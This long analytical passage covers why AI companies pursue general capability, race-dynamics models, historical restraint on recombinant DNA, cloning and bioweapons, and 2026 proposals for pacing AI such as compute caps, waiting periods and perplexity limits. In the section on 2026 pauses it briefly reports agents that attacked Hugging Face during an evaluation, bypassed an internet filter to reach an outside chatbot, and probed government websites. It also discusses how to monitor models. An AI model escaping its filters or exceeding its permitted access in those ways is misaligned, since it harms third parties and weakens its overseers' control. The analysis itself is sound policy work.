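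### A fairer test

A better experiment would vary the breadth of the training data and hold everything else fixed. Researchers could choose a subject such as organic chemistry and train five models with the same amount of computation. The first would be trained on chemistry alone, the second on chemistry and the mathematics and physics it depends on, the third on all of science, the fourth on science and software, and the fifth on everything. A sixth model, pruned from the fifth, would show whether cutting down a general model works better than training a narrow one from the start. Repeating this at three model sizes would take 18 models.

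Chemists would mark the results without knowing which model produced them, both on questions with known answers and on open tasks such as planning a year's research. The researchers would then try to teach each model an unrelated and dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, and record how much training it took. If a narrow model needed almost as little training as the general one, its narrowness would offer little protection.

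The most important result would be the trend across sizes. If the second model kept up with the fifth at all three sizes, chemists could have nearly everything a general model offers without anyone building one, and the test would be worth repeating in law, where fewer answers can be checked. If the general model's lead grew with size, choosing narrow systems would mean giving up more each year as AI improved.

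## What pushes AI companies towards general capability, and what pushes back

A company may prefer to build a general system even where a specialised one does the job as well, because it can sell the same model to many kinds of customer. Its investors, mission, staff and rivals also influence the choice. Much of this pressure is towards a model that is better than its rivals' or needs less supervision, rather than towards breadth.

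### One model, many markets

A frontier model costs the same to develop whether one industry uses it or a hundred do. Suppose a general model costs $10 billion, and a specialised model for a single market, such as contract law or chip design, costs $300 million. The general model is then cheaper for a company that wants to serve more than 33 markets ($10 billion ÷ $300 million). If each specialised model costs $50 million, the threshold rises to 200 markets.

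These prices are invented, and the break-even point moves a long way once other costs come in:

| Assumption | Specialised models at $300 million | Specialised models at $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost only | 33 markets | 200 markets |
| The general model also costs $100 million more per market to adapt and run | 50 markets | never |
| The company pays for a new general model every year for five years, while the specialised ones last | 167 markets | 1,000 markets |

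The last row is plausible, because AI companies now replace their best models several times a year, whereas biologists went on using AlphaFold 2 for years. So a general model isn't clearly cheaper. Its bigger advantage may be that the company doesn't have to choose its markets in advance. Once it has a general model, it can sell it to beekeepers and parish councils, for whom nobody would spend $50 million on a specialised model, and find out afterwards which customers pay.

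Anthropic's business partly fits this picture. In 2025 its CEO, Dario Amodei, said that most of its revenue came from other companies that build its models into their own products, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. But its sales are more concentrated than the argument suggests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that much of its recent growth comes from businesses that use its model Claude to write software and handle office work. A model that did only those two things might have earned much of the same money, although "office work" is itself a broad category.

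### What investors have paid for

Anthropic published detailed accounts for the first time in October 2026, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 14 times that of a year earlier. In November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

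Investors who pay such prices expect revenue to grow several-fold. Before the prospectus appeared, the investment-data firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that a valuation of $965 billion requires $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year at that pace, so its revenue would have to reach five to seven times that. Press reports before the listing put its value higher, at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

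To collect $345 billion a year from the employers of 10 million programmers, Anthropic would have to charge $34,500 per programmer. If it could sell to the employers of 100 million office workers of all kinds, $3,450 per worker would be enough. Finance favours breadth mainly because the more revenue investors expect, the more occupations the model has to be good at.

Contracts for computing power add to the pressure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company has signed up for about $800 billion of capacity over the next ten years. The five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic can leave some of the contracts early, but several of the biggest charge a minimum whether or not it uses the chips. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes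 that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. If Anthropic switched to selling only a few narrow products next year, it would still owe most of the money. It could run those products on the same chips, though, so the contracts give it a reason to sell a lot, but not specifically to build AGI.

David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic wants investors to pay for "a race to more autonomous AI" even though it admits that safety may not keep up. But investors have little formal power to insist on that race. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders collectively control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on normal matters. At the end of June the company still had about $132 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.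 The founders could therefore slow down without asking anyone's permission or soon running out of money, though their own shares and their employees' shares would be worth less.

### Where the computing power goes

The prospectus also gives the best public evidence of how a frontier developer divides its computing power between customers and research. Tom's Hardware took the totals from the filing and estimated the last two rows:

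| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the computing bill, down from 44% a year earlier. Including free users brings the share to about a third. In a column for Townhall, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute cites an estimate, without naming its source, that frontier developers use less than 40% of their computing power for inference (running finished models). That is broadly consistent, but the categories differ because inference also includes researchers' use of finished models, such as asking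 Claude to write an experiment.

Demand from current customers can't explain this division. Anthropic says its customers want more computing power than it has, and in the first half of 2026 it brought in nearly $7 for every dollar it spent serving them. Moving chips from research to customers would almost certainly have raised its income immediately. After the costs of serving, partners' fees and marketing, it kept about 66 cents of every dollar of revenue, or nearly $11 billion in six months. If it had stopped developing new models, it would have been extremely profitable for as long as its customers stayed.

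They might not have stayed long. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second, then grew by 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to customers who disliked several versions of Claude and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though he also mentions claims that demand falls in the summer. If his explanation is right, a developer that froze its models would lose much of its business within months. It would face this pressure even if it sold only programming tools.

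### AI that speeds up its own development

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Suppose a company's models make its research 1.5 times as fast. In a year it does 18 months' work, gaining six months on a rival without such models. It can then use the better models it has built to speed up its research further.

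Anthropic and OpenAI both report progress in automating AI research. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. In the same month OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and OpenAI aims to have a more independent automated researcher by March 2028.

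Anthropic and OpenAI both measured themselves. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI had needed human intervention. METR, an outside investigator, attributed most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. That finding makes the companies' claims harder to dismiss as advertising, but METR relied on evidence that Anthropic controlled.

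The incentive to automate AI research is probably the strongest of all, because a system that improves its own successors speeds up a company's research as well as bringing in revenue from customers. An AI researcher has to write code, plan experiments and judge results over long periods with little help, but doesn't need unrelated skills such as giving marital advice or recognising birdsong. The incentive therefore favours autonomy more than breadth, even though the systems that currently do this work are all general models.

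Self-improvement could also be bad for business, because customers could end up buying a product that its maker had not properly checked. According to CBS News, the company warns in its prospectus that a model might pass its flaws on to later models in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models could appear faster than the company can evaluate them.

### Missions, a contract and recruits

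OpenAI's charter makes AGI the company's purpose. Meta wants to go further, to superintelligence. Its head, Mark Zuckerberg, writes in *The Future is for Everyone* that he expects people to be using it within a few years and wants it to be available to everyone, mainly for invention. Such statements commit a company to very little. A contract that refers to AGI is more serious, because who gets paid can depend on how AGI is defined.

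OpenAI had a contract of this kind with Microsoft, its largest backer. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces it from 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license its "pre-AGI technologies". Once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. TechRadar reports that only OpenAI could trigger the clause, so it could escape an expensive obligation by reaching AGI or by saying that it had. The later test of $100 billion in profits made it much harder for OpenAI to declare AGI arbitrarily.

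In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. PPC Land reports that Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The revision therefore made a false declaration less likely, but it also allowed another very rich company to compete to build AGI.

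The clause seems to have ended in April 2026. Under a new agreement, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap, and Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032. Willison concludes that AGI no longer has any contractual effect. OpenAI launched Astra less than five months after the agreement. It had probably begun work on the model while the clause was in force, but nothing OpenAI has done since the clause ended suggests that the clause drove its behaviour.

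A mission may matter more for hiring. People in the industry often claim that the best researchers will only join a company that is trying to build AGI, but good evidence for this is hard to find, and the available evidence suggests that many staff care about how responsibly AI is developed. In an essay that Mowshowitz reviews, Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. Thayer reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter in 2026 urging the industry to "pace the frontier". A company that ignored such people could lose them, but they may still want to work on the most capable models, so a firm that made only narrow tools might not attract them either.

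### A model of the race

Rivals make most of these pressures worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition could affect safety.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

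Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The team also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. It stops cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

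With more rivals, a team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but carelessness helps it just as much. It therefore takes fewer precautions. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 2, which means that natural ability can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
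|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more hostility between them add to the danger, and so, less obviously, does knowledge of who is ahead. When every team knows the ranking, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

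However, adding teams can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner will probably be very capable and capable teams take fewer risks. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that teams compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut corners when they discover they are close.

The model's conclusions depend heavily on several assumptions. It has a single winner, but OpenAI and Anthropic both earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so coming second is hardly ruinous. If AGI is not a milestone, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, the race may have no finishing line. In the model, only the winner's safety affects the risk, but a company in third place can also release something dangerous. The model's teams also choose only once and can't respond to what they see the others do.

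Newer work relaxes that last assumption. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. When the danger is moderate, the firms may settle into either pacing themselves or racing forever, because each does best by matching the other. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing, but even very fast safety research doesn't rule out the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews such models, adds that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Secrecy may therefore make a race less intense when teams have no agreement, but it may also make an agreement harder to reach.

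*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states its main finding in its title. Its payoffs also show how two sensible teams can end up in trouble. If both always play safe, each earns 59 points. If both always play unsafe, each earns 68, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. An unsafe team that faces a safe one earns 121.6, multiplied by the same chance, and leaves the safe team with 5.4. Suppose the risk of disaster is 30%:

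| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You play safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| You play unsafe | 85.1 | 47.6 |

Each team does better by playing unsafe whatever its rival does, so both play unsafe and get 47.6 instead of the 59 they would get if both played safe. Mutual safety becomes stable only when the risk exceeds about 52%, and it becomes the only stable outcome above 92%. These thresholds depend entirely on the prizes in the game, but people worry that AI companies are in a similar position, where each would prefer everyone to be careful but gains by being less careful itself.

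### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that competition can also spread good behaviour, which it calls a "race to the top". One company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and then customers, recruits and journalists press the others to copy it. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

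Customers may push the same way. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. Zuckerberg agrees that a laboratory that neglects alignment will fall behind. Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision* reports that he held back Meta's AI agent, Muse, for several months to improve its privacy and security, and called the delay "the right thing for Meta" as well as for users. If they are right, precautions would raise a team's score, not lower it as Armstrong and colleagues assume.

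Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and OpenAI then made the same promise. Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment but says neither company has delivered everything it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

His more basic objection is that by racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, Anthropic encourages others to join both races. A company could set the same example from second place. He also thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are far from good enough, so getting everyone to adopt them would achieve little. Anthropic usually replies that safety research needs frontier models, but that is a reason to have such models, not to be the first to build them.

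Amodei's story about recruits is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because he is its only source. Mowshowitz also notes that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, which may lead other companies to overestimate how much such practices matter to candidates.

The race to the top probably works best where the customer would suffer if the model failed. A bank will pay extra for a model that doesn't delete its records. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger attack somebody else's hospital, and no reason to pay for the developer to start its next model later. Zuckerberg points out that companies may have to pay for the harm their systems do, which gives them a reason to care about strangers too, but this depends on the courts rather than on competition. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic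 won't slow capability growth unless the whole industry does, although it did postpone one large training run on its own in November.

### Companies with narrower aims

Specialised AI companies can still raise money, which suggests that competition doesn't force every company towards generality. Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet founded in 2021 to design drugs with AlphaFold and its successors, signed agreements with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis in 2024 and raised $600 million in 2025. That is a substantial sum for a company with one purpose, but less than 1% of what Anthropic raised in its listing. Alphabet also sells a general model, Gemini, so it didn't have to choose between specialised and general AI.

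Microsoft is a similar case. In November 2025, a month after it gained the right to pursue AGI alone, the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that it would build "humanist superintelligence". He meant systems that outperform people on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, and stay within set limits, rather than an unbounded and highly autonomous system. This is a real difference in aim, and Microsoft evidently thought it was viable. But Microsoft can specialise because it has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, and OpenAI is building the general model that Microsoft's customers use.

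Thayer praises Meta for pledging to devote most of its computing power to serving people. Mediafax's *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI*, which relays a Reuters report, reports only that Zuckerberg said a "significant majority" of Meta's computing power goes to products for users' immediate needs. That describes current use and isn't a pledge. These products aren't narrow either, since Muse can send emails, book travel, fill in forms and make purchases.

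Thayer wants the White House to get every frontier developer to commit at least 75% of its computing power to outside users. This would restrain research only if sales stopped growing. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. It could maintain that spending and still meet the target by spending $17.8 billion on serving users, about six times what it did spend. At its recent rate of growth, it could reach that level before long.

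The profits of specialised products are harder to interpret. A company can make money from a legal-research or programming tool without training a general model, but many such companies rent one from Anthropic or OpenAI, so their sales also bring in revenue for the general model's developer. Falling prices give these companies less reason to train their own models. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. AlphaFold did not rely on a rented general model because general models were not good at predicting protein structures.

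### What the money is for

Only one of these incentives, spreading a fixed cost over many markets, rewards breadth for its own sake, and cheap specialised models would weaken it. Investors want revenue, and they favour breadth mainly because no single occupation is likely to supply enough of it. Customers want the best model for their own work. Companies that hope to automate research have reason to build a system that can program and experiment unattended. These incentives therefore push companies towards general capability mostly as a means to what customers and investors reward now, and would push them towards something else if those rewards changed.

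AI companies have more reason to keep some general capabilities than others. Anthropic could probably remove advanced virology from Claude and lose very few of the nearly 12,000 organisations that spend at least $100,000 a year with it. If it stopped Claude from working for hours without supervision, it would lose a great many of them, along with much of the help Claude gives the company's own research. A company acting alone can therefore give up dangerous knowledge and lose fairly little, but it would lose much more by giving up autonomy, because its customers would move to rivals that kept it.

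## Whether AI development can be held back in practice

Competition gives each AI company a reason to keep going, so restraint has to come from laws, agreements or companies willing to accept losses. Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that such restraint is much more common than people in AI tend to assume. She and AI Impacts have listed technologies that people have not pursued despite strong incentives, including gene drives, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. In one of her examples, US regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.

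These cases show that people do not always build whatever is profitable. They provide little evidence of how often restraint works, because nobody has compiled a matching list of failed attempts. The vaccine ban is also a poor example to follow. It is more useful to study a few cases closely and find out what made people hold back.

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 eleven American biologists, led by Paul Berg, published a letter in *Science* that asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first involved giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The second involved joining DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, to DNA that multiplies inside bacteria. The request had no legal force, but Berg later wrote that everyone had complied.

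The deferral lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines on that basis in 1976. It could withdraw grants from scientists who broke them, while private companies followed them voluntarily. There were no accidents, and by the early 1980s the NIH had relaxed most of the rules.

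The NIH guidelines came under strain as soon as there was money to be made. In 1977 a San Francisco team trying to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA the NIH had not yet certified, and had to destroy its clones and start again. A Harvard team flew to Porton Down, a British germ-warfare laboratory, because it needed a facility secure enough for work with human DNA. The new company Genentech won the race to clone the gene with a version built from chemicals. The rules covered natural human DNA but not synthetic copies.

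The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments is the closest historical case to AI. The people who understood the technology raised the alarm, the dangers were uncertain, and the scientists intended to do the experiments eventually. But they paused two years before Genentech, an early biotechnology company, was founded. AI developers are considering a similar step when they already have tens of billions of dollars in annual sales and shareholders to answer to.

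### Human cloning

In February 1997, Ian Wilmut's team in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep, the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning people within days, and dozens of countries have since made it a crime. No binding worldwide treaty prohibits it, and the United States still has no federal ban. A 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning has no legal force, and 34 countries voted against it. Even so, nearly 30 years after Dolly, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. A religious sect claimed to have done it in 2002 but never produced any evidence.

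Law explains only part of why human cloning has been held back. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy infants. Few doctors would try that on women, and very few people want a clone badly enough to pay for one. Barnett and colleagues reasonably treat cloning as a special case, since demand for it is far weaker than for AI, which hundreds of millions of people already use.

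The case shows that countries can hold back in parallel without a treaty or inspectors if their publics find the thing repellent. It also shows how such restraint can fail. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, although most of his profession had agreed not to attempt this. A court sent him to prison, but only after the twins had been born.

### Biological weapons

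Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, and nearly every country has joined. It allows defensive research and has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its own weapons programme almost as soon as it had signed. A network called Biopreparat, which officially made civilian medicines, worked on smallpox, plague and anthrax, and the programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The West learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik,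 defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, about 20 years after it began.

Of the three cases, this one is the most like a race between states. Military rivals faced each other, cheating was easy to hide, and the Soviet Union, the largest country to sign, cheated on a huge scale. The United States still stayed out of the race, largely because it had nuclear weapons and thought germs were unreliable in battle. The Soviet violation gave Moscow no decisive advantage, but someone who expects superintelligence to decide who rules the world can't assume a secret violation would be as harmless.

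Large AI training runs are easier to detect than the production of biological weapons. A fermenter for anthrax looks like one for vaccines and fits in an ordinary factory. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, and about 40 megawatts of electricity. An operation of that size is hard to hide from a government that is looking for it.

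### What AI companies held back in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so by its own account, pausing is practical only for a company that is well ahead.

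In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and both former leaders of the Superalignment team, Sutskever and Leike. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. This is a more modest request than a call to slow down, which is how the letter is often described. They write that the world lacks such tools today and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

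Companies then began to hold things back anyway:

| Announced in 2026 | What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release | Two weeks |
| August, OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| September, OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
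| September, OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given |
| November, Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |
| November, Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse |
| November, Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in research on stronger ones | 14 days per model |

Most of OpenAI's steps followed problems with its own systems. In July, a swarm of its agents attacked the software company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The Press Trust of India reported that the September pause came after an agent in a training run bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

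OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore stopped highly valuable work without a law or a treaty. This is evidence against the view that competition makes every pause impossible, but weaker evidence that they would stop for a danger that hadn't yet caused them public embarrassment. Their rivals didn't follow. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's announcement, counts four frontier models that Google has released since mid-October.

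### Amodei's case for pacing

In September, Amodei (2026) argued for going slower in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which convinced him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months, by taking over much of the internet.

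He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about dangerous behaviour. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study these behaviours. This is a much better argument for delay than a general wish for caution, because it gives the extra time a specific purpose. It also weakens the common objection that waiting only postpones the same problem.

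Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turns this into an outline for US legislation with five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models, and the government could block a release, or even training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
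3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without people. A much more capable new model could not help to improve later ones during a waiting period.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, according to UA.News, and an agency could extend it. Safety work would be largely exempt. Under the fifth principle, lawmakers could either limit the computing power companies use to improve capabilities or block models above certain thresholds until their safeguards catch up. Amodei prefers thresholds, which an agency would set. He wants states to be able to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules.

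### Six weeks and 14 days

Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. Dozens of technical staff have moved from improving capabilities to alignment and security, and more than 100 others are due to join them.

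Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also reports his estimate that these companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. The delay is small compared with Anthropic's own rate of progress. METR found the company's models improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, and at that rate the other 46 weeks of the year produce as much progress as 87 weeks used to. Smaller experiments also continue during the delay.

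Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't verify the delay, because they never saw the original November date and won't see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic's prospectus had already listed the delay in October as a risk to investors. The post still holds that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay.

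The 14-day wait is easier to judge. Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 km/h would have been fairer. He supposes that Claude needs six more generations once self-improvement takes off, so waiting 14 days for each would take 84 days in total. Under the law Amodei proposes, each wait would be 60 to 90 days and the total would be 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two he hopes for.

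Even that is an upper limit, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. How much a wait delays research depends on how much better the new model is at it. The delay is very small if the new model is only slightly better, but if it is twice as good, the rule holds back exactly the jump that Amodei is worried about. The design is therefore sensible even if Anthropic's trial version is tiny.

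### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published a short statement. OpenAI proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

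Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants the test at the first threshold to be monitorability, meaning whether people can tell what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It wants the same standards for everyone so that careful companies don't lose out, and says its own September pause came at "a real competitive cost". OpenAI also says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control.

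In this statement, OpenAI concedes more in principle than Amodei has in any of his proposals. He wants to slow the approach to superintelligence, while OpenAI accepts that there could be a level developers should not pass even when they can. But the statement contains no number or date. UA.News notes that OpenAI does not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. A promise never to build something unsafely also leaves open who decides what is safe, and so far OpenAI has decided for itself.

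### Counting computation

Any limit on AI development needs a measure, and existing laws use training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and California's SB 53 applies its frontier rules above 10²⁶ FLOP. Both thresholds trigger duties such as testing and reporting, whereas the caps Aguirre wants would prohibit any training that exceeds them. Compute is attractive as a measure because developers can calculate it before they start training, and inspectors can check it against the number of chips and the electricity bill.

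Better training methods weaken these thresholds over time, as they would Aguirre's caps. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If a government capped compute at a tenth of what some dangerous capability now requires, better methods would bring that capability under the cap after about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months. The confidence interval gives a range of 17 to 47 months.

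Inspection also gets harder. A training run that needs 29,000 chips today would need 2,900 after those 27 months, and many more organisations own 2,900 chips than 29,000. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic research, the 27 months would shrink to about 13. An agency that lowered the cap to keep up would have to know how fast the companies it regulates were improving their secret methods.

### Perplexity

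OpenAI would rather measure what training achieves than what goes into it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity. He regards modern AI as mostly a way of drawing on one simple process, training a very large predictor, and thinks progress on that process is the best guide to what is coming.

Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by text it hasn't seen. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the passage has *N* tokens, then

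log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. Its log-perplexity is 0.66 and its perplexity is 1.93, so on average it was about as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Lower scores are better.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the scores OpenAI disclosed. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, as is usual:

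| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An upgraded model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.7 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

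These small differences add up over a long text. Going from 0.80 to 0.76 makes each actual token about 4% more probable on average. Over 1,000 tokens, the better model assigns the true text a probability more than 200 quadrillion times as high.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a perplexity score that their models won't go below until there are better ways to monitor AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects AI-driven research to bring a great many advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute as a basis for limits, because a cleverer training method lowers the score and so counts towards the limit. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this point, though he is unsure that perplexity is the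 right measure for pacing AI development.

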